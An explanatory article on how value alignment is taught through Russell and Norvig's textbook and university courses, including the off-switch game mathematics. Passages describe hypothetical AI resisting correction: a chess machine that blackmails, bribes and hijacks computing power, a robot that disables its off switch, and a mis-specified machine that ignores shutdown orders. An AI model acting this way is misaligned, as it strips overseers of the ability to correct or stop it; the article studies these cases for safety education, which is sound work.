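# Value alignment in standard AI textbooks and university AI safety courses

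## Value alignment, the textbook and the computer science degree

The value alignment problem is how to make the objective that people put into a machine agree with what they actually want. Computer science students can meet it in general AI textbooks or in courses on AI safety or alignment. Among the textbooks, this means above all *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which has raised the problem in its first chapter since the fourth edition of 2020. Universities have started a number of the courses since then. It is easy to look up what the books and courses contain, but harder to establish how many students they reach, which depends on how universities choose books and structure degrees.

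### The standard model

Early AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from the notion of rationality in philosophy and economics. Russell explained to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) that, on this view, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objectives. For example, programmers define checkmate and design an algorithm to pursue it, or a driver enters a destination and a navigation app finds a route. Russell calls this way of building machines the standard model, a phrase borrowed from physics, and points out that control theory, statistics, operations research and economics use the same approach.

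The standard model works well for tasks that come with an objective, such as chess, but driving does not come with one. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig consider a designer who gives a self-driving car the objective of reaching its destination safely. Other drivers make mistakes and equipment fails, so every drive carries some risk of injury, and a strict objective of safety would keep the car in the garage.

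Suppose a trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of injury and staying in the garage carries none. A car whose only objective is to minimise injury will stay in the garage. The obvious fix is to give arrival a value too, and to let the car leave whenever that value exceeds the harm of an injury multiplied by its probability. If the designer rates an injury as ten million times as bad as an arrival is good, the expected harm of the trip equals the value of ten arrivals and the car still stays. If the designer rates it as a hundred thousand times as bad, the expected harm equals a tenth of an arrival and the car leaves. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the result depends on a ratio that somebody had to choose, and most people would struggle to say what theirs is.

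The objective also needs numbers for how much the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake to avoid shaking the passenger. Russell and Norvig think such questions are hard to answer in advance. They use the term "value alignment problem" for the general difficulty of getting the machine's objective to agree with our true preferences.

Russell and Norvig accept that, as in ordinary engineering, a designer can correct a system's objective by trial and error in a laboratory or simulator, where the system can be reset. They deny that this is good enough for capable systems at work in the world, where a wrong objective does damage before anyone corrects it, and a more intelligent system does more damage. The owner of the car in the garage notices the fault at once and loses only a journey, but a car that gave too little weight to injury would seem satisfactory until it hit someone.

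### Safety, alignment and ethics as course labels

Course catalogues are more likely to use the labels "AI safety", "alignment" or "AI ethics" than "value alignment", and universities do not use these labels uniformly.

AI safety is the wider of the two technical labels. It covers harm and failure from any cause, including cases where nobody doubts the objective. Russell gives an example from his own research group, in which Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lose to an average player who adopts an unusual but legal style of play. The programs pursued the right objective, winning, but apparently failed to generalise to positions unlike those in their training. Specialists call such faults robustness problems, and a safety course may spend weeks on them without covering what a machine's objective ought to be.

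"Alignment" is a narrower term with two uses. One is the value alignment problem just described. The other developed around large language models, where "alignment" often means post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Russell's testimony describes the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Thousands of people rank the model's possible answers for qualities such as accuracy and politeness. The system learns from these rankings how to score answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. According to Russell, this makes racist remarks and dangerous advice rarer but does not eliminate them.

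The two uses are connected because in both, nobody writes the objective down in full and the system has to infer it from human judgements. But a student could learn to run the whole procedure well without hearing any argument about what happens when a capable machine pursues the wrong objective. A course with "alignment" in its title may therefore teach the argument, the procedure or both.

AI ethics courses deal mainly with fairness, privacy, bias and accountability. They mostly study present harms, such as a system that treats some groups worse because its training data reflect past biases. In his testimony, Russell treats these separately from the prospect of losing control over machines more capable than people. The two subjects overlap in the choice of objective. In *Peter Norvig* (2021), an interview with Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Norvig said that good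 optimisation algorithms now exist and that the pressing questions are what to optimise, whose interests to serve and whether the result is fair to everyone. The first is the alignment question, the third is central to ethics courses, and the second belongs to both subjects.

The textbook also mixes the labels, covering ethics and safety in a single chapter along with the philosophical question of whether machines can really think. Pearson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the publisher's page for the Global version of the fourth edition, advertises new sections on privacy, fairness, the future of work and safe AI. "Ethics and safety of AI" on a syllabus could therefore mean a lecture on biased data, a lecture on value alignment, or a short discussion of both.

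### The textbook and its adoption count

Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs its Center for Human-Compatible AI. Norvig was a director of research at Google for many years. Their book first appeared in 1995, with new editions in 2003, 2009 and 2020. In an October 2026 interview, Norvig said that a fifth edition was on hold because Russell wanted to wait until how deep learning works was fully understood, while Norvig wanted a regularly updated subscription with runnable code, which the publisher could not offer. The 2020 edition is therefore still current.

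Russell and Norvig say the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence* is meant for undergraduates but can also be used in graduate courses. The only prerequisite is second-year knowledge of algorithms, data structures and complexity, though first-year calculus and linear algebra help with some topics. They allow about a week of lectures for each of the 27 chapters, so the whole book takes two semesters, and they expect one-semester courses to select chapters. The Global version of the fourth edition has 29 chapters and more than a thousand pages before the appendices, according to Russell and Norvig's contents list. At a chapter a week, a fifteen-week course covers about half of it.

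The usual measure of the book's reach is the number of universities that use it. Norvig's home page, *Peter Norvig*, puts it at more than 1,500 worldwide. Biographical notes on Russell show the number rising over the years, from 1,300 universities in 116 countries (BBVA OpenMind) to 1,400 in 128 (CERN's *Russell, Stuart*) and 1,500 in 135 (Munk Debates' *Stuart Russell*). These numbers are based on a list on the book's own website, which included 1,549 schools by December 2023.

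The number of schools on the list is poor evidence about value alignment, though impressive for any textbook, partly because the list spans editions. In 2009 Russell and Norvig already mentioned a list of over 1,000 schools "that have used the book", so roughly two thirds of today's total had adopted it more than a decade before the fourth edition existed. Some of those schools have surely moved to the new edition, but others may teach from old copies or have dropped the book, and the total would be the same.

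The count also doesn't show which chapters a course uses. The fourth edition's material on alignment is spread across a few pages in the introduction, short technical sections in the middle and a discussion near the end, so a lecturer can teach from the book for a semester and cover all of it or none. Chapter numbers in a syllabus can mislead too, because the US and Global versions number some chapters differently. The section on machines with uncertain objectives is in "Making Simple Decisions", which is chapter 16 in the US version and chapter 15 in the Global version.

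The count is of schools, so a university where one lecturer assigns the book to twelve students counts the same as one where eight hundred take the course every year. Five Books' *Books by Peter Norvig* reports that the book is among the top-ranked AI texts in the Open Syllabus Project, which collects syllabuses and ranks the books on them. This confirms that lecturers assign it widely, but doesn't show which chapters they cover or how many students they teach.

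### The structure of a computer science degree

A computer science degree combines required courses, which every student must pass, with electives, from which each student chooses a certain number. *An Analysis of the Math Requirements of 199 CS BS/BA Degrees* (2024), a study of degrees at 158 US universities, defines core classes as those that all majors must complete. It excludes mathematics required only for electives because students can avoid those classes. Students can likewise miss a warning about fixed objectives if their university teaches it only in electives.

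The introductory AI course, where Russell and Norvig's book fits most naturally, usually comes in the third or fourth year, after the courses on algorithms and data structures that it depends on. It is often an elective, although the Foresight Institute's *AI: A Modern Approach*, an undated summary of a talk by Norvig, says that AI is now a requirement. That may be a fair description of the trend, but it is not true of every degree, even among the newer degrees in AI itself. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) found that 92% of American AI majors require a general AI course. The rest require a course in machine learning, the part of AI concerned with systems that learn from data, and at least one of them offers introductory AI as an option. Only 24 programmes, or 36.4%, require both a general AI course and one on ethical AI. Since a student can graduate in AI without the general course,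 it is not safe to assume that every computer science graduate has taken it.

Machine learning courses also tend to use textbooks other than Russell and Norvig. A student who takes machine learning instead of general AI may know more about how current systems work than a classmate who did the opposite, but may never have read any of that book.

A third kind of course is the graduate seminar, in which a small group, mostly master's and doctoral students, reads recent papers with a professor who works on the subject. A professor can usually start a seminar without changing the requirements of any degree, which makes it a convenient place to introduce a new subject. As a result, a university can offer a course on AI safety while nearly all its computer science undergraduates graduate without taking it.

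### From adoption to learning

Four things have to happen before a passage in a textbook becomes something a student knows:

1. A lecturer or department adopts the book, in an edition that contains the passage.
2. The syllabus assigns the passage.
3. The lecturer teaches the matter in class, or sets homework or an examination question on it.
4. The student learns it, well enough to explain the problem some time later.

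Adoption lists are evidence of whether a course uses the book, syllabuses of whether it assigns the passage, and lecture slides and examinations of whether it teaches the passage. Finding out whether students remember it requires asking them. The losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all computer science students take a course that uses the fourth edition, half of those courses assign the passage, half of these teach it, and half of the students taught it remember it. One student in sixteen would then know about value alignment from the book.

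The third step may be the hardest because of the work students do in AI courses. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Norvig observed that teachers assign a well-defined problem with a given dataset and objective, and that students come to see their job as building a model that maximises that objective. Norvig added that in working life they have to define the objective themselves. Homework of this kind makes the standard model a habit. Students may spend fourteen weeks earning marks for maximising fixed objectives after reading in the first week that such objectives are a mistake in the long run.

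A commentator on an internet forum noted in 2020 that the most popular AI textbook, used at almost 1,500 colleges and universities, now explained the value alignment problem clearly in its first chapter. The fourth edition did so in the authors' own voice, with a teal triangle in the margin to mark the point. The commentator predicted that everyone with a computer science degree from that year onwards "is going to know from the teal ink that there's a problem", but granted that other important ideas had yet to become popular.

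Taken literally, the prediction failed within weeks, because the book appeared at the end of April 2020, when that year's graduates had nearly finished their courses. A more charitable reading is that within a few years the ordinary computer science graduate would have learned from the textbook that a machine with a fixed objective is a problem. Even on that reading, the argument moves from adoption, the first step, to knowledge, the fourth, without establishing the two in between.

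The charitable version also makes two claims, that graduates know about the problem and that they learned of it from the textbook. The first could be true without the second, because graduates might have learned of the problem from the news, a dedicated course, or the public argument about chatbots that began after the book was in print. A survey in which most students recognised the problem would support the first claim. Supporting the second would also require evidence that courses had assigned the textbook's page on it.

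## What the textbook said before 2020 and what it says now

Russell and Norvig have written about the possible dangers of AI since the first edition of their textbook in 1995. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, that the first edition ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but came to no firm conclusion. By 2020 they had moved the question to the opening pages and offered an answer. How much of a change this was depends on what the third edition already contained.

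### The third edition

The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2009, has 1,052 pages before the appendices. Its main discussion of risk, a section called "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence", starts on page 1034. Russell and Norvig give a paragraph or two each to lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, people losing their sense of being unique, harmful uses of AI and the loss of accountability. They give three and a half pages to the possibility that AI's success might mean the end of the human race, according to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Two more pages at the end of the book return to the question of what happens if AI succeeds. The first chapter mentions the subject only twice, in passing, on pages 12 and 27, according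 to the 2011 forum post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*.

Russell and Norvig name three ways in which an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software. First, it could misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system falsely detects an attack and launches a counterattack. Second, it could have the wrong utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes. Their example is a system designed to minimise human suffering over time. Because people find ways to suffer even in paradise, the system's best plan would be to end the human race as soon as possible. The third danger, which they consider the most serious, is that the system's learning could turn it into something its designers never intended.

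They discuss the learning case in more depth, mostly by reporting what others had said. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wanted designers to build in friendliness, a desire not to harm humans, from the start and in a way that would survive both their own mistakes and later changes in the machine. A fixed utility function would not work because morals change, and a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that can revise its values might notice that people kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and conclude that it can kill humans for the same reason. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had suggested that even a chess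 program could endanger society. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, had similarly said that a program set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build computers.

The commentator who posted extracts from the new edition of *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020 contrasted it with this style, in which one scholar says this and another says that. The contrast is broadly fair, though it undersells the third edition a little. Russell and Norvig gave the example about human suffering in their own voice, and anyone who understood it had understood the value alignment problem. But they had no name for the problem, and they discussed it hundreds of pages after the chapters on utility, decisions and learning that it concerned. They also drew a different remedy from the chess program, which was that a system able to learn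 and alter itself needs safeguards. They did not object to a program that stayed as its designers made it and simply played to win.

### Russell's change of mind

Russell writes that by the third edition, many people had begun to think that superhuman AI might be bad, but few of them were mainstream AI researchers. By 2013 he was convinced that the subject belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That year he organised a panel on the impacts of AI at IJCAI, one of the field's main conferences. In November he tried out his ideas on a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London.

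A year later he made the case to other scientists in "The Myth of AI", a conversation on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate. The conversation was partly a response to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. MIRI replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some of the participants had misunderstood the usual argument and had probably not had time to read the book.

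Russell's reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), is more useful for understanding the textbook. He conceded that many arguments for alarm had been unconvincing, especially those in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. He himself worried about machines that make high-quality decisions, with quality measured by expected utility under a function that a person has presumably specified. That function may not match the values of the human race, which are very difficult to pin down. He also argued that any sufficiently capable system has reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at any task.

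Russell added that when an outcome has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, an optimiser will often set the rest to extreme values. Suppose a program divides 100 units of water between farms and a river, and its objective counts only the harvest. If more water always means a bigger harvest, the best plan sends all 100 units to the farms and leaves the river dry. Better optimisation makes the outcome worse here, because a weaker program might have left some water in the river by accident.

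AI researchers had always tried to improve decisions irrespective of the utility function, so Russell concluded that they had to change their goal to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He wanted them to treat value alignment as an intrinsic part of AI, much as containment is an intrinsic part of nuclear fusion research. Fusion researchers work on containment themselves because a reactor that can't contain its plasma doesn't work.

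In the essay, Russell did not yet propose the remedy that he and Norvig now teach, which is to make machines uncertain about their objective. That idea became the programme of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) sets out the centre's model in three parts: the machine's objective is to help people realise the future they prefer, the machine is explicitly uncertain about what they prefer, and human behaviour provides evidence about it. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning would learn something about how much the owner values coffee, without adopting that preference as its own.

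The textbook revision was a deliberate part of this programme. Russell argues that solutions are irrelevant if people ignore them, and he lists "a revised textbook edition" among the centre's ways of spreading the new model, along with *Human Compatible*, keynote talks, advice to governments and documentary films. *Human Compatible* appeared in October 2019, about half a year before the fourth edition, and Russell hoped it would also persuade specialists to rethink their fundamental assumptions.

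In the preface to the third edition, Russell and Norvig described their primary aim as conveying the ideas that had emerged from fifty years of AI research and two millennia of related work. In the new pages of chapter 1, they instead argue for a change that most of the field had not made. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but it gives a lecturer who disagrees, or who wants to teach what the field does now, some reason to skip those pages.

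### The two passages in chapter 1

The fourth edition's opening section, on what AI is, ends with "Beneficial machines" (section 1.1.5). Russell and Norvig write there that the standard model has been a useful guide but is "probably not the right model in the long run". They give the example of the self-driving car in the garage, name the value alignment problem, and then return to chess, where the objective had seemed to cause no trouble.

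In the current edition, a chess machine able to reason and act beyond the board might improve its chances by hypnotising or blackmailing its opponent, bribing the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking, or hijacking additional computing power. Russell and Norvig insist that this behaviour would not be unintelligent or insane, because it follows logically from making winning the machine's sole objective. The third edition presented a dangerous chess program as Omohundro's hypothesis, and that program was dangerous because it could alter itself. The machine in the current edition doesn't have to alter itself to be dangerous, and needs only enough freedom to act and no objective except winning.

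Russell and Norvig argue that nobody can anticipate all the ways a machine with a fixed objective might misbehave, so a designer can't solve the problem by forbidding blackmail, then hypnosis, then bribery. They propose a different kind of objective, in which the machine pursues people's objectives while being uncertain what those are. It then has an incentive to act cautiously, ask permission, learn about preferences by observation and defer to human control. They write that we ultimately want agents that are provably beneficial to humans.

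Readers of Russell's 2014 essay had already questioned the word "provably". One objected that people's values differ, so no machine can be aligned with everyone's, and that "human being" has no mathematical definition from which a proof could start. Another replied that a machine could still serve some combination of everyone's values reasonably well unless those values conflicted dramatically. "Beneficial to humans" is an easier standard to meet than "aligned with human values", but a proof would still need a definition of benefit, which people also disagree about.

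Section 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI", comes thirty pages later and closes the chapter. A 2025 report by the investment firm BOND quotes its main argument about benefits, which is that civilisation is the product of human intelligence, so access to much greater machine intelligence would substantially raise the ceiling on human ambitions. On superintelligence, Russell and Norvig still cite Yudkowsky and Omohundro, but they also quote Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, before the field of AI had a name, Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

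Russell and Norvig call the general unease about superintelligence the gorilla problem. About seven million years ago, a line of primates split into one branch leading to gorillas and another leading to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no control over their future. If success in AI would put people in the same position, then perhaps research should stop and people should give up the benefits. Russell and Norvig don't recommend this. They say that if superhuman AI were a black box from outer space, it would be wise to be cautious about opening it. But people design AI systems, so machines could take control only through a design failure, and Russell and Norvig recommend finding out where that failure would come from.

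Russell and Norvig trace the idea to a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had seen Arthur Samuel's draughts program learn to beat its creator. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really desire. Russell and Norvig call this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and regretted it when he touched his food, drink and family. They remark that in such stories the third wish is to undo the first two. People who gave the wrong purpose to a machine like the one Wiener described could not undo their mistake.

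The argument moves quickly from gorillas, which lost out to a cleverer species with its own aims, to Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The connection between them is the claim in Russell's 2014 essay that a capable machine has reason to protect itself and gather resources whatever its task. The closest these two passages come to that claim is the hijacked computing power in the chess example, thirty pages earlier. A student could well finish the chapter understanding why a badly chosen objective produces a bad result, but not why that result would be machines in control.

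Russell and Norvig's solution to Wiener's predicament is to avoid giving the machine a definite purpose. The machine should try to achieve human objectives while accounting for its uncertainty about what they are.

### The later chapters and their share of the book

Russell and Norvig end section 1.5 by directing the reader to four later chapters. In chapter 16 of the US version, they show that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. Chapter 18 introduces assistance games, and chapter 22 covers inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices. In chapter 27, on philosophy, ethics and safety, they explain that this inference is difficult because a complicated mental process connects preferences to choices. For example, a driver who takes a wrong turn didn't prefer the longer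 way home. They add that preferences may be inconsistent, even within one person and especially across a group.

The Global version of *Artificial Intelligence*, which followed the US version in May 2021 according to a bookseller's page, covers these topics in chapters 15, 17, 23 and 28. It has an extra chapter, on the role of knowledge in learning, and puts several others in a different order. The table lists the sections with their starting pages, taken from the contents lists of both versions. The last column gives the number of pages from the start of each section to the start of the next heading, which is the same in both versions.

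| Topic | US version | Global version | Pages in the whole section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial machines | 1.1.5, within 1.1 (p. 1) | 1.1.5, within 1.1 (p. 19) | 4 |
| Risks and benefits of AI | 1.5 (p. 31) | 1.5 (p. 49) | 3 |
| Unknown preferences and the off switch | 16.7 (p. 553) | 15.7 (p. 543) | 4 |
| Assistance games | within 18.2 (p. 605) | within 17.2 (p. 595) | 21 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 22.6 (p. 812) | 23.6 (p. 863) | 3 |
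| Ethics of AI, including safety | 27.3 (p. 986) | 28.3 (p. 1037) | 19 |

These sections add up to 54 pages, or about 5% of the main text in either version, but that greatly overstates the amount of material on alignment. "Beneficial machines" takes up about one page of its section, and assistance games are one topic in a long section that mostly teaches ordinary game theory. Counting only one page for "Beneficial machines", three for assistance games and four for safety in the closing chapter reduces the total to 18 pages, a little under 2% of the book. The page counts for assistance games and safety are guesses, but doubling both would still leave the share below 2.5%. A similar count for the third edition, which has three and a half pages on the end of the human race and two on the success of AI, gives about 0.5%.

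The share roughly tripled but remained small. The earlier placement matters more, since the problem now comes up within the first five pages.

The closing chapter still doesn't start until page 981 of the US version, and most of its ethics section covers subjects other than alignment. *Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety*, a set of lecture slides with nearly the same title as the chapter, gives an idea of the mix, with six definitions of fairness followed by trust and transparency and the future of work. Pearson's web page for the US version of *Artificial Intelligence* omits safety from the chapter's title, listing it as "Philosophy and Ethics of AI", and gives the wrong chapter number because the list leaves out the chapter on computer vision.

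### What the algorithm chapters teach

In section 1.5, Russell and Norvig call it "perhaps unfortunate" that researchers have done almost all their AI work within the standard model, and they admit that almost all the technical material in the edition therefore reflects it. They describe what they offer within the new framework as "some early results".

A student who reads only the algorithm chapters therefore learns little beyond the standard model. The chapters on search present problems with a goal and a cost for every step, and the chapters on games include a definition of winning. The chapter on sequential decisions covers agents that maximise a predefined reward, and most of the chapter on reinforcement learning covers agents that learn to collect one.

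The algorithms remain useful under the new model. Russell describes it as strictly more general than the standard model, which is the special case in which the machine knows the objective completely. A navigation system that is uncertain whether its passenger prefers the fast road or the scenic one still uses the same search algorithms to find both routes. But the student has practised using them with a fully known objective, without being told that this is a special case.

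Most of the book's material on alignment is easy to miss because it comes at or near the end of a section or chapter. "Beneficial machines" is the last part of its section, "Risks and Benefits of AI" is the last numbered section of chapter 1, and the material on unknown preferences is the last numbered section of its chapter. Inverse reinforcement learning is second to last in the chapter on reinforcement learning. A lecturer who runs short of time and drops the end of each chapter will unintentionally drop most of this material.

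### How readers received the change

The warmest responses to the 2020 edition came from people who already worried about AI, and they had also welcomed the third edition, which gave the subject a few pages near the end in 2009. MIRI was happy to see its work getting "such mainstream academic exposure" in those pages. A commenter on the 2011 forum post thought the pages had given the subject its biggest boost in legitimacy that came to mind. Another complained that Russell and Norvig had misread Yudkowsky by describing the challenge in terms from economics and politics, as one of mechanism design and of checks and balances. These readers' enthusiasm in 2020 is weak evidence of how much the book had changed, because a few pages had already pleased them so much.

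One forum reader also raised a technical objection to the new text's claim that a machine has an incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. The reader pointed out that designers know other ways to create this incentive, such as giving the machine a utility function that directly rewards being shut down. Another reader replied that the claim probably holds in the setting in which Russell and Norvig prove it. Both could be right, but a first-time reader of section 1.5 sees the claim without that setting.

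Some leading researchers outside AI safety praised *Human Compatible*, which makes the same argument at greater length. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, called it essential reading for those who care about the future. Judea Pearl, known for work on probability and causation, wrote that the book "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns about control. Publishers choose favourable endorsements, and Pearl was also a contributing writer to the fourth edition. Still, Pearl reported changing his mind, and his opinion carries weight with the people who teach from the textbook. Neither the endorsements nor forum posts are much help in judging how those teachers received the new first chapter.

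### The next edition

Pearson still sells the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, and there is no fifth. Pearson's web page for the Global version gives July 2024 as the publication date, but that book is the fourth edition, with the same 29 chapters. In its spring catalogue of new titles, Pearson (2026) lists new editions of textbooks on computer vision, databases and computer networking, but no new edition of Russell and Norvig's book. A 2026 blog post describes new chapters on language models, and even gives a page count for the material on scaling, but it cites no source.

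Students in 2026 are therefore reading a text that Russell and Norvig finished before the public had used a chatbot built on a large language model. The chapter on deep learning for language ends with pretraining and the state of the art around 2020, and has no section on post-training. A student who has heard post-training called "alignment" and looks the word up in the textbook will instead find the older problem of value alignment.

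## The mathematics of uncertain objectives in the fourth edition

In chapter 1, Russell and Norvig claim that a machine that is uncertain about people's objectives has reason to let them switch it off, but they leave the mathematics behind this claim to later chapters. It requires only expected values, two integrals and a small game, so a third-year student can follow it. Much of it condenses papers that Russell wrote at Berkeley with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. Dragan is also a contributing writer to *Artificial Intelligence*.

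### The off-switch problem

Section 16.7 of the US version concerns Robbie, a robot assistant, and Harriet, a busy human. Robbie is deciding whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel room and doesn't know whether she would want it. Let *u* be the utility of the booking to Harriet, which is positive if she is better off with the room and negative if she is worse off. Not booking has utility zero. Robbie aims to maximize Harriet's utility and represents its uncertainty about *u* as a probability density P(*u*).

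Robbie can book at once, or it can propose the booking and wait. If it waits, Harriet either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Assume for now that she always chooses whichever is better for her. Russell and Norvig write the expected value of each option as two integrals, one over the bookings Harriet would dislike and one over those she would like:

Value of acting = ∫ u P(u) du (over u < 0) + ∫ u P(u) du (over u > 0)

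Value of deferring = ∫ 0 · P(u) du (over u < 0) + ∫ u P(u) du (over u > 0)

The integrals for acting and deferring are identical over positive *u*. Over negative *u*, acting brings Harriet every bad outcome, while deferring replaces each with zero because she says no. An integral over negative values can't exceed zero, so deferring is never worse than acting. It is strictly better whenever Robbie assigns nonzero probability to Harriet disliking the room.

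Suppose Robbie believes *u* is spread evenly from −40 to +60, so the density is 1/100 throughout. The integral over positive *u* is 60²/200, or 18, and the integral over negative *u* is −40²/200, or −8. Acting is worth 18 − 8 = 10 and deferring is worth 18. The difference of 8 is the expected harm that Harriet's veto prevents. Doing nothing is worth 0, so Robbie has no reason to switch itself off either.

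A more confident Robbie still defers to Harriet, but gains less by doing so. If it believes the room's value to her is between −10 and +90, it is 90% sure that she wants the room. Acting is then worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5.

The result first appeared in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper compares the reasoning to a standard theorem about the value of information, which says that a decision-maker who can learn something for free before choosing never expects to do worse. Here the information is Harriet's answer, and Robbie gets it by leaving the off switch alone. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the section on unknown preferences comes straight after the one on the value of information, so students meet the off switch as an application of what they have just learned.

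Without that information, uncertainty gives Robbie no reason to leave the off switch working. Suppose the switch trips at random half the time. Waiting is then worth 5, half the 10 that Robbie expects from booking, so Robbie does better to disable the switch and book. It is as uncertain about Harriet as before, but the switch no longer depends on what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine that cannot learn more about its objective can replace its uncertainty with the average and behave in the same way.

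### When Harriet makes mistakes

Suppose instead that Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, whether or not she would like the room. The benefit of 18 now gets through only when she answers correctly, and the harm of 8 gets through when she doesn't:

Value of deferring = 18(1 − p) − 8p = 18 − 26p

This beats acting, which is worth 10, only if *p* is below 8/26, or about 0.31. Deferring is worth 12.8 if Harriet is wrong one time in five, so Robbie should still ask, but only 7.6 if she is wrong two times in five, when Robbie should book without asking. At *p* = 0.5 her answer carries no information, and deferring is worth 5, as with the lightning.

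The same calculation works for any beliefs. Write *G* for the expected benefit from bookings Harriet would like and *L* for the expected harm from those she would dislike. Deferring beats acting when *p* is below *L*/(*G* + *L*), so a robot that expects little harm should defer only if mistakes are rare. For the confident Robbie, with beliefs from −10 to +90, the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Neth (2025) uses this example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* and observes that the mistake needn't be a slip by the person, since a bad connection could turn a yes into a no, or people might lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves.

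A constant error rate is crude, because people are less likely to get an important choice wrong than a trivial one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a "noisily rational" person who lets the robot go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. With β = 10, Harriet would wrongly refuse a room worth 5 to her about 38% of the time, but a room worth 30 only about 5% of the time. If Robbie's beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is:

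Advantage = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here *S* is the average rate at which Harriet's chance of saying yes rises with *u*, and *C* is the probability that she overrules what Robbie would have done alone. A switch that trips at random has *S* = 0, which leaves only the loss. *S* is large when Harriet's answers follow her interests closely, and it counts for more when Robbie is very uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution, covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

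This theory implies that a machine should sometimes refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not show the child a big red off switch. Few people would disagree, but the same formula applies to an adult if the machine is confident enough in its own judgement and rates the adult's poorly. The machine might be wrong about both.

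Making the machine as uncertain as possible would make it less useful, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick out a plan worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Questions also take up Harriet's time. If each one lowers her utility by 1 unit, the first Robbie should still ask, since it gains 8 units by asking, but the confident one gains only half a unit and should not.

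### Objections and replies

The derivation doesn't support Russell and Norvig's claim in chapter 1 that a machine gains by leaving its off switch alone if and only if it is uncertain about people's objectives. If Robbie believes that the action's utility to Harriet is between +10 and +50, it is uncertain about her utility, but acting and deferring are both worth 30, so it gains nothing by asking. To gain, it must be uncertain whether the action is good or bad, as Russell and Norvig's own derivation shows. The "only if" half is doubtful too. A machine that knows exactly what people value may still not know a fact about the world that they know, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If Harriet knows that the hotel has closed for repairs and Robbie doesn't, Robbie should ask her, however well it knows her tastes.

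The forum reader's alternative, a direct reward for shutting down, is logically possible, but Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows why it is not an easy solution. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly, and so produces nothing. Carey also tries a reward equal to what the machine would have earned by carrying on. The machine then accepts shutdown if it would lose a little by avoiding the button, but avoids the button if it would gain even slightly, for instance by reusing the button's parts. *The shutdown problem* (2024) also proves three theorems showing that, under conditions that look harmless, an agent will often interfere with the button, either to stop people pressing it or to get it pressed, even when it has to give something up to do so.

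Carey's main objection is more damaging, since it concerns a machine that is uncertain about its objective in the wrong way. In one of Carey's games, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe action is worth 1. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The result is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the machine ignores an order to shut down. It is still uncertain about θ, but nothing the person could tell it about θ would change its choice. In 5% of games, the sign error is present and θ is 1, so the risky action is actually worth −50. These games lower the average result by 2.5, which the other games can't make up because no outcome is worth more than 2.

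If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person can get an average of 0.9 from the same game. This works only if the machine can't reach its goal without anyone getting the chance to give the order. Carey would still rather rely on one small piece of code that people have verified than on every part of the machine's beliefs being right.

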